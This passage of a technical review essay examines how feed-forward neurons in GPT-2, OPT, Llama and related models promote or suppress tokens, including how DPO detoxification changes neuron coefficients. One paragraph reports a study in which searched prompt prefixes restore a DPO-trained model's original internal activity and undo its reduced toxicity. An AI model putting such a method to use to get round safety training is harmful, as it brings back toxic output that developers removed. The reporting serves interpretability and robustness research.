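Whether an update raises "dog" or lowers "cow", "dog" ends up about five times as likely as "cow". But raising "dog" makes "cat" and "goat" less likely, while lowering "cow" makes them more likely. Adding the same constant to every token's score can't turn one update into the other, so promotion and elimination can be told apart as long as there are other tokens to compare against.

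Centring makes use of this. It subtracts the average score over the vocabulary from each token's score:

s_w − s̄ = m_i (e_w − ē) · v_i

Here s̄ is the average score and ē is the average row of the output embedding matrix. A positive centred score means the neuron raises the token relative to the average vocabulary entry, and a negative score means it lowers it. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, adding 2 to the score of "dog" alone changes the average by only 0.00004, so "dog" gets a centred score of almost exactly 2 and the other tokens' centred scores stay near zero. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, centre the embedding matrix before they analyse any neuron. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, centre it when they score a single target token but not when they take the difference between two tokens, because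 the average cancels.

Centring the scores by subtracting their average is the best available defence of the 2022 distinction. In the first example, the average score is 1, so the centred scores are 0 for "cow", +2 for "dog" and −1 for "cat" and "goat". The version with 3 subtracted gives the same four numbers. On this reading, the sub-update promotes "dog", and "cow" loses first place even though the sub-update neither promotes nor demotes it. Geva and colleagues believe this happens in most elimination events.

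Chen and colleagues overstate what centring does when they say it makes the score measure how much a component raises the token's probability. The probability of "cow" falls from 46% to 16% even though its centred score is exactly zero. Centring compares a token with the average vocabulary entry, but the change in its probability depends mostly on the tokens that were likely in that text.

Centring scores on the unweighted average is also a convention, and it gives a rare word fragment the same weight as "the". If a sub-update adds 4 to half the vocabulary and nothing to the other half, centring turns this into +2 and −2, so the neuron appears to suppress as much as it promotes. Describing it as a neuron that promotes half the vocabulary is equally consistent with the model's predictions. There is little such ambiguity for neurons that affect a small set of tokens.

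The skew of a neuron's scores also stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. It is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skew is positive when a few tokens score far above the rest, as when a neuron raises only "dog", and negative when a few score far below, as when it lowers only "cow". A negative coefficient reverses the sign. Gurnee and colleagues use skew to classify neurons. It describes the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't show what happens to a particular token.

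Geva and colleagues computed their scores with the uncentred matrix. Repeating the test with centred scores would require subtracting the same vector from every row of that matrix, and would show whether the average for falling tokens is still near zero.

### Layer normalisation

Before the last multiplication, GPT-2 normalises the residual stream. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales each entry by a learned factor. The division applies to the sum of everything in the stream, so the same sub-update moves the final logits less when the other contributions are large. Chen and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, which keeps the contributions additive but ignores a neuron's effect on the standard deviation.

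In 2022, Geva and colleagues normalised each value vector separately and compared its top 30 tokens with those of the original vector. The overlap was 64.5%, measured as the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two lists, which corresponds to about 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30. This suggests that normalisation largely preserves which tokens a vector favours, but the comparison doesn't show how strongly the vector acts once it is part of a full residual stream.

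Gurnee and colleagues found that neuron 945 in the last layer of a 24-layer GPT-2 has one of the longest weight vectors in the model, but its token scores vary less than those of any other neuron. When they forced its coefficient to larger values, the standard deviation of the residual stream rose sharply. The logits moved closer together and the model became less certain, while the ranking of the true next token hardly changed. In the four-animal example, halving all the original logits would lower the probability of "cow" from 46% to 36% and raise that of "goat" from 6% to 13%, although no token would receive a score. A larger coefficient sometimes made the model more certain, so Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the neuron's role is more complicated.

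A ranking by coefficient times vector length would tend to include a neuron like this whenever it is active. Its token scores are close to zero, so it would pull the averages in the 2022 table towards zero even though it changes every probability.

### Effects that pass through later layers

A token score measures a neuron's direct effect, the amount it adds to a logit if no later layer responds to its output. But later attention and feed-forward layers read the residual stream, so an early neuron also has indirect effects through them. It can raise the logit for "dog" by activating a later neuron that promotes "dog", even if its own score for "dog" is zero.

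Later layers can also erase what an early component wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found an example in a four-layer model with GELU activations. Direct logit attribution is the general name for multiplying a component's output by the output embedding matrix, and a token score is the version for a single neuron. Janiak and colleagues followed the output of one attention head in the first layer on 300 samples of the model's training text. To measure how much of the output b was still present in a later residual stream a, they computed

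(a · b) / ‖b‖²

The ratio is 1 if all of b is present and 0 if none is. It stayed close to 1 until the third layer, where six of the eight attention heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first head's output and together removed about 91% of it. When the researchers stopped these six heads from reading that output, most of the erasure disappeared, so the heads were responding to it.

After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and direct logit attribution still credits the first head with part of the lead that "bottom" has over "top". Janiak and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the corresponding activation from another. They replaced the head's input with input from unrelated text. Its apparent contribution stayed the same, whereas the contributions of four other heads changed sharply.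 The first head was raising "bottom" relative to "top" regardless of the sentence, and later heads were cancelling most of that effect.

Chen and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the answer is "Alice". Their method traces a prediction back through the model and gives each component credit for its contribution. They compared these sentences with others in which no name repeats. Components in the third to seventh layers that earlier causal experiments had linked to the task appeared in the trace 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name repeated. Components in the first layer appeared about equally often in both sets of sentences, so their high credit is little evidence that they contribute to the task specifically.

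Erasure can distort the 2022 result in both directions. An early neuron may get a large positive score for a token that later layers then remove, and the neuron that removes it gets a negative score that looks like suppression of the token. Saturation events are partly protected because the rising token must stay on top through every later layer, but elimination events have no such condition. The evidence from the four-layer model concerns one attention head, so it doesn't show how often feed-forward neurons are involved in erasure in larger models. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing components on varied prompts and using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution.

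### Several token groups in one vector

A positive score may also be a side effect. A neuron has only one value vector, so when it fires, it raises the score of every token that the vector promotes. If the vector promotes both drinks and legal terms, and the neuron fires on a sentence about coffee, it will also raise the score of "plaintiff".

Avrahamy and colleagues tried to separate such groups in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Their method searches for directions close to a neuron's weight vector in which a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest score near zero. After finding a direction, it hides the tokens with extreme scores and searches again, 50 times per vector. They applied the method to 100 random neurons in each of two layers per model.

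They then removed one direction at a time from the value vector and prompted the model to describe what remained. The removed direction's top 50 tokens appeared 87% to 90% less often. When the researchers removed a different direction from the same neuron, those tokens appeared 14% to 24% more often on average, with wide variation between cases. Some of the drop follows from the design, since removing a direction that favours certain tokens lowers their scores. The other groups of tokens still appeared, which is better evidence that one vector can hold several separable sets of tokens. The experiment shows what the model can read out of an isolated vector, which may differ from the neuron's effect in ordinary text.

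The mixture doesn't affect the arithmetic of promotion, because the score for "plaintiff" rises by the same amount whether or not the word fits the text. It does matter for skew and for the claim that neurons promote concepts. A vector that raises one group of tokens and lowers another group of similar size by the same amount has a skew near zero, even though it promotes and suppresses tokens substantially.

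## Turning sub-updates up to change what a model writes

The 2022 event test only recorded scores while the models ran, so it could not show what the sub-updates cause. Geva and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed the sub-updates. They reasoned that if GPT-2 predicts by promotion, turning up neurons that promote harmless words should make its text less toxic.

### Ten coefficients set to 3

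The researchers searched the top tokens of the value vectors in the 24-layer GPT-2 for words such as "safe" and "peace", and picked ten vectors by hand in under five minutes. The "transparency" vector is one of the ten. Another favours "peaceful", "stable" and "calm", and two favour forms of "thank". They then fixed all ten coefficients at 3, whatever the text. Since 3 replaces each neuron's own coefficient m_i, the direct change to the logit of token w is a sum over the ten neurons:

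Σ_i (3 − m_i)(e_w · v_i)

Nine of the neurons are in layers 14 to 19, so later layers can also react to the change.

The test used 1,225 prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, chosen because they tend to provoke extremely toxic completions. GPT-2 continued each prompt for 20 tokens, and a continuation counted as toxic if the Perspective API, an automated grader, scored it above 0.5. Geva and colleagues compared their method with two others that eliminate words at the output. Self-debiasing finds the words that become more likely when the model is encouraged to be toxic and lowers their probabilities. A word filter sets the logits of banned words to minus infinity.

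| Method | Toxic completions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 58.5% | 21.7 |
| Ten vectors picked by hand | 30.8% | 25.3 |
| Ten vectors chosen only for low toxicity | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| Self-debiasing | 37.2% | 23.9 |
| Word filter | 46.9% | not reported |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a sample of text. A rise from 21.7 to 25.3 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next tokens fell by about 14%. The intervention that reduced toxicity the most therefore also worsened the model's predictions the most.

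Turning up the hand-picked vectors affected more than individual words. Threats fell from 16.4% of completions to 6.0%, while the word filter left them at 16.3%, presumably because text can be threatening without containing a banned word.

For the third row of the table, Geva and colleagues used the Perspective API to score the top 30 tokens of each value vector for toxicity, then drew ten vectors at random from those scoring below 0.1. A vector that favours units of measurement can pass this test. The small effect of these vectors shows that what the vectors favour matters, and that disturbing ten neurons, or favouring words that merely aren't offensive, is not enough to lower toxicity much. The size of the contrast is less certain, because it rests on one random draw and the random vectors also raised perplexity less. Raising their coefficients until perplexity matched would have made the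 comparison stricter.

The contrast doesn't show that toxicity fell because polite words rose. A vector with "thank" at the top of its ranking may have insults at the bottom, and a coefficient of 3 would then lower the insults directly. Random vectors would be less likely to have insults there, so direct suppression would produce the same contrast. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) reports value vectors of this kind in the same size of GPT-2. For example, the lowest-scoring tokens of neuron 1307 in layer 11 include "darn", "freaking" and stronger words. Geva and colleagues chose their ten vectors by the top tokens alone and did not report the scores of toxic words.

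### Forced suppression works too

The 2022 intervention supports the claim that GPT-2 responds to forced promotion, but not the claim that it ordinarily predicts by promotion. A constant coefficient of 3 is far from normal operation. Yang and colleagues found that on similar prompts, 87% of this model's neurons have a negative average coefficient, which GELU keeps close to zero.

Forcibly suppressing value vectors also changes what the model writes. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) searched the same size of GPT-2 for value vectors that promote toxic tokens. They first trained a linear probe, a single vector whose dot product with the residual stream indicates whether a text is toxic. The probe correctly classified 94% of the held-out comments from a labelled dataset of 561,808. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest in direction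 to the probe. The top tokens for neuron 770 in layer 19 are swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", while those for neuron 771 in layer 12 include "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".

Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of one such vector from the residual stream at the last layer while the model wrote. On 1,199 toxicity-provoking prompts, subtracting the vector of neuron 770 lowered the toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe lowered it to 0.245. Perplexity rose to between 23 and 24. After "You are such a piece of", the unmodified model's top candidates were a swear word, "work", "trash" and "garbage". Subtracting the vector of neuron 770 moved "work" to first place and the swear word to second, and "trash" and "garbage" dropped out of the top five. This looks like elimination, since "work" was already second and the subtraction lowered the other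 three.

Forced promotion and forced suppression both work in GPT-2 because a logit is a sum, which a researcher can add to or subtract from. Their success therefore doesn't show whether the model ordinarily promotes tokens or eliminates them.

Lee and colleagues also studied GPT-2 without altering it, which shows more directly how the model ordinarily works. They took 295 prompts that GPT-2 continues with a particular swear word and used the logit lens to follow that word's probability through the layers. The largest increases all came from feed-forward layers. This fits promotion, but a probability can also rise because other tokens' scores fall.

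### What preference training changes

Developers usually make models less toxic by further training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one preferred (y⁺) and one not (y⁻). It minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the original model, β a constant and σ the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred continuation gains on the other.

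*MetaSteer* (2026) points out that, for a single next token, the difference between the two tokens' log probabilities is h · (e₊ − e₋), where h is the final residual stream and e₊ and e₋ are the tokens' output embeddings. Because this is a difference between two logits, it doesn't distinguish promoting one token from suppressing the other. Which of these a trained model does is an empirical question.

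Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation came from GPT-2 itself, and the other from a version of GPT-2 steered towards toxicity. About 6,000 of the 24,576 pairs they prepared were enough. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed, and every parameter vector kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. The toxic value vectors remained, but their coefficients were smaller.

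The coefficients fell because the residual stream had shifted away from the patterns that the toxic neurons detect. Lee and colleagues traced the shift to small changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but most GPT-2 neurons have slightly negative coefficients on these prompts. A negative coefficient reverses the change in the value vector, which pushes the residual stream in the direction of the shift.

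To test this account, they multiplied the input weights of just seven toxic neurons by ten in the trained model. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, so DPO had left the toxic neurons able to promote toxic text. But this is again a forced intervention, and it doesn't show how much of DPO's effect depended on those neurons.

### Weaker toxic sub-updates and stronger opposing ones

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to measure how much of DPO's reduction in toxicity comes from smaller coefficients on the most toxic value vectors. They ran the original model with the coefficients of chosen neurons fixed at their post-DPO averages, and scored its text with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier. Patching the 256 neurons most aligned with a toxicity probe reproduced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B.

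The rest is spread over the whole model. For each neuron, Yang and colleagues projected the sub-update m_i v_i onto the probe before and after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity afterwards, and the others pushed more. They divided the neurons that helped into four groups, according to the direction of the value vector and the sign of the original coefficient:

| Value vector points | Original coefficient | Original sub-update | Effect of DPO |
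|---|---|---|---|
| Towards toxicity | Positive | Toxic | Weakens it |
| Away from toxicity | Negative | Toxic | Weakens it |
| Towards toxicity | Negative | Opposes toxicity | Strengthens it |
| Away from toxicity | Positive | Opposes toxicity | Strengthens it |

Yang and colleagues describe both groups whose vectors point away from toxicity as promoting "anti-toxicity". This is misleading for neurons with negative coefficients, because their sub-updates pushed towards toxicity before training and DPO made that push smaller.

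They patched the groups one after another, beginning with the two whose toxic sub-updates had weakened. The order makes it possible to estimate how much each kind of change contributed:

| Toxicity score | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Weaker toxic sub-updates patched in | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
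| Stronger opposing sub-updates added | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Model after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Share of the patched drop due to weaker toxic sub-updates | 81% | 14% | 66% | 54% |
| Share due to stronger opposing sub-updates | 19% | 86% | 34% | 46% |

(An appendix to the paper gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221, which doesn't affect the shares.)

Weaker toxic sub-updates account for most of the drop in GPT-2 and Gemma and about half in Mistral. The figure for Llama is doubtful. Each of the four groups contains about a quarter of Llama's helpful neurons, and they contribute about equally when measured by projection. But patching them one after another lowered the score by 0.008, 0.023, 0.074 and 0.113. The effect seems to build up as more neurons change, so the groups patched last account for more of the measured drop. Patching in the reverse order might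 have given a very different split.

The four groups also make DPO look more orderly than it is. They contain only neurons whose change helped, so patching them should lower toxicity almost by construction. In GPT-2 and Mistral, patching them lowered toxicity more than DPO did, because it left out the neurons that pushed the other way. Patching only those opposing neurons raised GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.853. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.004) between the change in a neuron's coefficient and its alignment with the probe, and call the changes largely random. Random changes would also make about half the neurons push less towards toxicity, and patching only that half could well make the text less toxic. A useful control would be to patch in changes from training on neutral text, selected in the same way.

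Another experiment avoids this selection by using no coefficients from a DPO model. Yang and colleagues weakened toxic sub-updates and strengthened opposing ones by 1% each, in 55% of the neurons. Toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2 and 0.241 in Llama, about the same as after DPO. The models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences matched the originals less well. Llama's word-overlap score fell from 0.225 to 0.196, compared with 0.221 after DPO. Very small changes in both directions are therefore enough to reduce toxicity this much when they are spread across many neurons, and suppressing toxic text can consist largely of promoting it less.

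All these shares depend on how well the probe represents toxic output. The highest-scoring tokens for Mistral's probe are nearly all swear words, but those for Llama's include "en", "kommen" and "iyah". A smaller projection on Llama's probe is therefore weak evidence that toxic tokens score lower.

### Results from 2026

In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026), Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues compared DPO with two other training methods. All three methods changed coefficients most in neurons whose value vectors pointed most strongly towards or away from toxicity, and least in neutral ones. This is compatible with the near-zero correlation that Yang and colleagues found, because Sepahvand and colleagues measured only the size of each change. Large changes at both extremes can cancel out in a correlation if their signs are mixed.

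Sepahvand and colleagues' own method, REPO, trains the model until a small classifier can no longer tell toxic continuations from harmless ones by their residual streams. REPO changed the most toxic neurons much more than DPO did, and its effect was harder to undo. In the 24-layer GPT-2, DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.224, and REPO to 0.206. They then searched for prompt prefixes that would make the trained model's internal activity resemble the original's. With these prefixes, the DPO model scored 0.660, worse than before training, while the REPO model scored 0.208. In Gemma 2B, the same attack raised the DPO model's score only from 0.244 to 0.269. The GPT-2 result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that DPO leaves toxic neurons intact, but the attack doesn't identify which neurons brought the toxic text back.

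Work on small instruction-tuned models also points to the feed-forward layers. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) edited weights to subtract a toxic direction when the input looks toxic. Editing feed-forward layers reduced the share of unsafe responses by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B, according to one of their two classifiers. Editing only attention layers raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. The layers they selected were early in TinyLlama and late in Llama-3.2-3B, so the best depth for suppressing toxicity differs between models. Their printed formula for the edit gives a matrix of the wrong shape for a feed-forward layer, so it is unclear exactly what they subtracted.

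## Neurons in OPT models that subtract the token they detect

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found neurons that lower the score of one particular token when the model has just read it. They studied OPT, a family of open pretrained models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. To their knowledge, this was the first example of a mechanism that specialises in removing information from the residual stream, which Elhage and colleagues had speculated about in 2021. Janiak and colleagues explain that removing old information would free up space in the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons.

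### Which neurons count as token detectors

OPT's feed-forward layers use ReLU, so a neuron's coefficient is either positive or exactly zero. Voita and colleagues call a neuron active when its coefficient is positive, and an inactive neuron adds nothing to the residual stream. Separating active from inactive neurons in GPT-2 would require an arbitrary threshold, because GELU almost never outputs exactly zero. As in WikiLM, an active neuron always lowers the score of a token with a negative static score.

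Voita and colleagues recorded which neurons were active on more than five million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, mathematics problems, Reddit and code. They loaded the models one layer at a time, which let them study even the 66B model on a single GPU. In some layers of the 66B model, more than 70% of the neurons were never active on a larger sample of over 20 million tokens. These "dead" neurons are in the first half of the network, where many of the remaining neurons respond to only a few tokens. The researchers suggest that early layers mostly handle simple patterns such as single words, and that a large model has enough neurons for some to specialize in individual patterns.

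They looked for token detectors in three steps:

1. Keep the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95% of activations.
2. For each of these neurons, list the tokens that activate it at least 95% of the time they occur.
3. Keep the neuron if the listed tokens together account for at least 95% of its activations.

If T is the list, a token detector satisfies

P(active | current token is t) ≥ 0.95 for every t in T

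P(current token is in T | active) ≥ 0.95

For example, a neuron that responds to "weather" only in forecasts fails the first condition. A neuron that always responds to "weather" but also often responds to "storm" can fail the second. The list may contain more than five tokens, because rare variants of a word add little to the total. One neuron in the 66B model detects eight forms of "he", "him" and "himself". The test ignores the start-of-text marker, which causes most of the activations of many neurons.

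The 66B model has 5,351 token detectors, less than 0.5% of the roughly 1.18 million neurons in the first half of the network. No layer detects more than about 1,500 tokens, but each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers don't, and together they cover over 10,000. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so most tokens have no detector. If the model also removes those tokens, it must do so another way.

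Smaller models have fewer detectors. The 350M model is an exception, with no dead neurons and few signs of neurons dedicated to particular tokens. It also applies layer normalisation after each attention and feed-forward layer, while the other OPT models apply it before.

### Both ends of the vocabulary projection

Geva and colleagues interpreted value vectors by their highest-scoring tokens. Voita and colleagues also looked at the lowest-scoring ones. Three of their examples from the 66B model show the pattern:

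| Layer | Detected token | High static scores | Low static scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | title | holder 0.08, holders 0.07 | title −0.09, titles −0.07 |
| 5 | weather | patterns 0.11, conditions 0.10 | weather −0.07 |
| 10 | school | girl 0.10, boy 0.09, district 0.09 | school −0.15 |

The high-scoring tokens are plausible continuations, as in "title holder", "weather patterns" and "school district". The low-scoring tokens include the word that activated the neuron, but the match is not always exact. The "weather" neuron gives slightly lower scores to the word fragments "bart" and "antry" than to "weather", and the lowest-scoring tokens of the "he" neuron are forms of "his", which it does not detect.

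More than 80% of token detectors have value vectors that point away from the tokens that activate them. Random vectors would do so about half the time, and with thousands of neurons, chance alone can't explain the difference. But the sign of a static score depends on the choice of zero point. If these value vectors slightly lowered the scores of most tokens, many would point away from the tokens that activate them without targeting those tokens specifically. Comparing the activating tokens with others of similar frequency would test this, but the paper reports no such comparison.

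The examples in the table are stronger evidence, because "school" ranks near the bottom for its neuron no matter where zero lies. Voita and colleagues note that not all detectors' triggers rank this low, but they don't report how many do.

They also didn't record the size of the coefficients, so the strength of the suppression is unknown.

### Buried or removed

At the first layer, the residual stream consists of the current token's embedding plus a vector for its position. By the last layer, it has to represent a prediction of the next token. Voita and colleagues contrast two accounts of how the current token disappears. In the implicit account, the token's embedding stays in the stream, but later additions obscure it. In the explicit account, some components subtract it.

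The ratio that Janiak and colleagues used for an attention head's output can also be applied to the token's embedding, to distinguish subtracting the embedding from adding other vectors to the stream. Suppose the embedding has length 1 and the layers add vectors at right angles to it that sum to a vector of length 5. The ratio stays at 1, but the cosine similarity between the stream and the embedding falls from 1 to about 0.2, because the embedding is still fully present but makes up a small part of the stream. If the layers also subtract 90% of the embedding, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the cosine similarity to about 0.02.

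A falling cosine is therefore compatible with both accounts. Burial also affects later layers. Each one normalises the stream before using it, so the old embedding becomes a smaller part of the layer's input as the stream grows.

Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the current token. Their evidence is the direction of the detectors' value vectors, which shows that these neurons subtract from the token's embedding when they are active. It doesn't show how much of the embedding is left after all the layers, because attention layers and other neurons could add the token back or subtract much more of it than the detectors do.

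### How far this contradicts promotion

The 2022 elimination hypothesis is about competition between candidates for the next token. The current token is usually a poor candidate, since few texts contain "weather weather". If "weather" had no chance of coming next, lowering its score would do little to make the model predict "patterns" instead.

In early layers, however, the current token may well have the highest logit. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) notes that OPT-125M, OPT-350M and the GPT-2 family use the same matrix for input and output embeddings. If the current token is "weather", the residual stream therefore starts with the embedding of "weather", and the token's logit is the dot product of that embedding with itself, which tends to be large. *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of an attention head in GPT-2, points out that without correction, a model with shared embeddings tends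 to predict that the current token will repeat.

Predictions decoded from intermediate layers are consistent with this. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, report that in OPT-125M the logit lens often ranks the input token first in more than half the layers. Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, found a similar pattern in a newer model, Gemma-2-2B. They checked whether the current or the next token was among the top five at each layer, using 1,000 Wikipedia sequences. The switch from current to next token came around layer 17 of 26 in Gemma-2-2B, and at different depths in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B.

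A neuron that lowers the current token's score in these layers is therefore lowering the score of the top candidate, as the elimination hypothesis predicts. But the same sub-update also promotes other tokens. For example, if "weather" has a logit of 3.0, "patterns" has 2.0, and the "weather" neuron has a coefficient of 8, the neuron adds 0.88 to "patterns" and subtracts 0.56 from "weather", so "patterns" leads by 2.88 to 2.44. "Weather" would still lead without the reduction (3.0 to 2.88) or without the increase (2.44 to 2.0). The change in order requires both effects, so it is a mixture in the 2022 paper's terms.

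The OPT finding seems to conflict with the layer-by-layer analysis of GPT-2, in which the top candidate's mean score was zero or above through most of the model. If the current token is often the top candidate in GPT-2's early layers too, the ten largest sub-updates don't lower its score on average. Neurons that detect the token could still lower its score if they are rarely among the ten largest. Gurnee and colleagues found GPT-2 neurons that respond to single tokens, mostly in the first two layers, but this supports only the finding that neurons detect tokens, not that they subtract them.

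### What early layers can reveal

The token detectors are in the part of the network where vocabulary projections are least reliable, and Belrose and colleagues list OPT-125M as one of the models on which the logit lens works poorly. A high score for "patterns" at layer 5 may therefore not mean that the neuron makes the model more likely to predict "patterns".

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured the angle between each layer's output and the final logits in 12-layer models with shared embeddings. For feed-forward layers, the angle was about 85° through most of the network and fell to about 55° over the last four layers. At 85°, a layer's output contributes very little directly to the final logits. This weakens the claim that early neurons promote the next token, but it is little evidence about whether they subtract the current one. The final logits mostly concern other tokens, so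 a layer could subtract the current token's embedding and its output could still be nearly at right angles to them.

In models that share input and output embeddings, the most negative token scores in a value vector's projection onto the vocabulary are easier to trust than the highest ones. The residual stream begins with the input token's embedding, so when that token is "weather", a value vector with a negative score for "weather" points against a vector that was in the stream from the start. This holds whether or not the early layers represent predictions in the same way as the last layer.

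A detector that subtracts a token's embedding may not remove all information about the token, though. *Copy Suppression* cites earlier work on GPT-2 small which found that later components often rely more on the first feed-forward layer's output than on the embedding to identify a token. The explicit removal that Voita and colleagues describe could therefore lower the logit of "weather" while later layers still identify the word from another direction.

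### Later tests of removal

There seems to be no published experiment that switches off OPT's token detectors. Such an experiment would set their coefficients to zero whenever their tokens appear, then measure how much of each token's embedding remains and whether the model's predictions get worse.

*Copy Suppression* reports the nearest causal test in an appendix. The researchers subtracted the token embedding from GPT-2 small's residual stream just after the first feed-forward layer. The average loss on 3,000 web documents fell from 3.047 to 3.044, a slight improvement, so the model evidently doesn't need the embedding after that layer. But the result doesn't show that GPT-2's own neurons remove the embedding, because the researchers removed it themselves.

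Other work shows that individual neurons can erase information. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) replaced the output of an attention head in Pythia-160M with its output on other text. In many of the selected cases, the last-layer neuron that compensated most for the replacement had been lowering the relevant logit, and afterward lowered it less. The neuron had apparently been cancelling part of the head's contribution, which is different from removing the current token.

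Neurons whose output opposes their input also occur elsewhere. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that they are active very often, unlike detectors that respond to a handful of tokens. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls such neurons depletion neurons.

Evidence from Llama suggests that most tokens stay readable. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) trained probes to recover tokens from the residual stream of Llama-3-8B. The probes lost accuracy at the last token of words and names that span several tokens, but not at other tokens. They would normally not lose accuracy on a single-token word such as "weather". This counts against the idea that Llama completely removes token identity, but a probe can use any direction in the stream, so it may succeed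 even after a neuron has subtracted the embedding. *The Geometry of Inference in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) likewise notes that token information can remain in other directions after its experiments project out the input token's embedding.

Lys and colleagues tested whether carrying the current token forward harms predictions. They trained 150-million-parameter models in which a layer could shrink the incoming residual stream before adding its output. When the models learned where to do this, accuracy on four text datasets rose by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points. These gains are small, and they can't be attributed to weakening the current token alone, because the method weakens everything in the stream, including useful context.

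*TIDE* (2026) does the opposite and adds the token's identity back to the residual stream at every depth, on the grounds that feed-forward layers distinguish poorly between tokens that appear in the same context. If so, losing the current token's identity would be harmful, and a model could avoid this by lowering the token's score while keeping its identity in other directions.

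## Neurons that raise or lower a set of tokens, by depth

The OPT detectors subtract single tokens in the first half of the network. Near the end of GPT-2 and Pythia models, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that lower the scores of whole sets of tokens. One lowers the scores of the integers from 1700 to 2050, which mostly occur in text as years. These neurons are a bigger problem for the promotion account than OPT's detectors, because a year is often a plausible next token, while a repeat of the current word seldom is.

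### Classifying a neuron by its token scores

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with five copies of the 24-layer GPT-2, trained on the same text from different random starting weights. Each copy has 98,304 neurons. For every neuron, they computed the cosine similarity between its value vector and each token's output embedding:

cos(v_i, e_w) = (v_i · e_w) / (‖v_i‖ ‖e_w‖)

This is the static score with the lengths of both vectors divided out. Each neuron then has 50,257 scores, one per token, and three statistics describe their distribution. Variance measures how widely the scores spread. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, and it is high when a few tokens lie far from the others. Skew shows on which side those tokens lie. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3 and a skew of 0.

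- A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew. It raises a small set of tokens and leaves most others nearly unchanged. One such neuron raises the same range of years that the neuron above lowers.
- A suppression neuron has high kurtosis and negative skew. Besides the year neuron, Gurnee and colleagues show one that lowers tokens containing an opening parenthesis.
- A partition neuron has high variance. It splits the vocabulary into two large groups, raising one and lowering the other. One example raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

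The statistics are easy to work out for a made-up vocabulary in which 1% of the tokens are years and every score is 1, 0 or −1:

| Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 for years, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| −1 for years, 0 for the rest | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| +1 for half the vocabulary, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 for years, −1 for another 1%, 0 for the rest | 0.02 | 0 | 50 |

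The neuron in the last row counts as neither a prediction nor a suppression neuron, because its skew is zero.

Skew is a fairer test than the sign of a score, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the skew unchanged. If the neuron in the second row also added 2 to every token's score, the score for years would rise from −1 to +1, but the skew would still be −9.8. A common offset affects cosines in a more complicated way, because it also changes the lengths of the embeddings. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this problem by centring the embedding matrix first.

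Skew describes only the weights, though. In gated models, the coefficient can be large with either sign, so the same neuron can promote year tokens in one text and suppress them in another.

### Where each type appears

In all five copies of GPT-2, prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the halfway point of the network, and suppression neurons suddenly become much more common at the very end. This pattern could have been an artifact of GPT-2's shared input and output embeddings, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same results.

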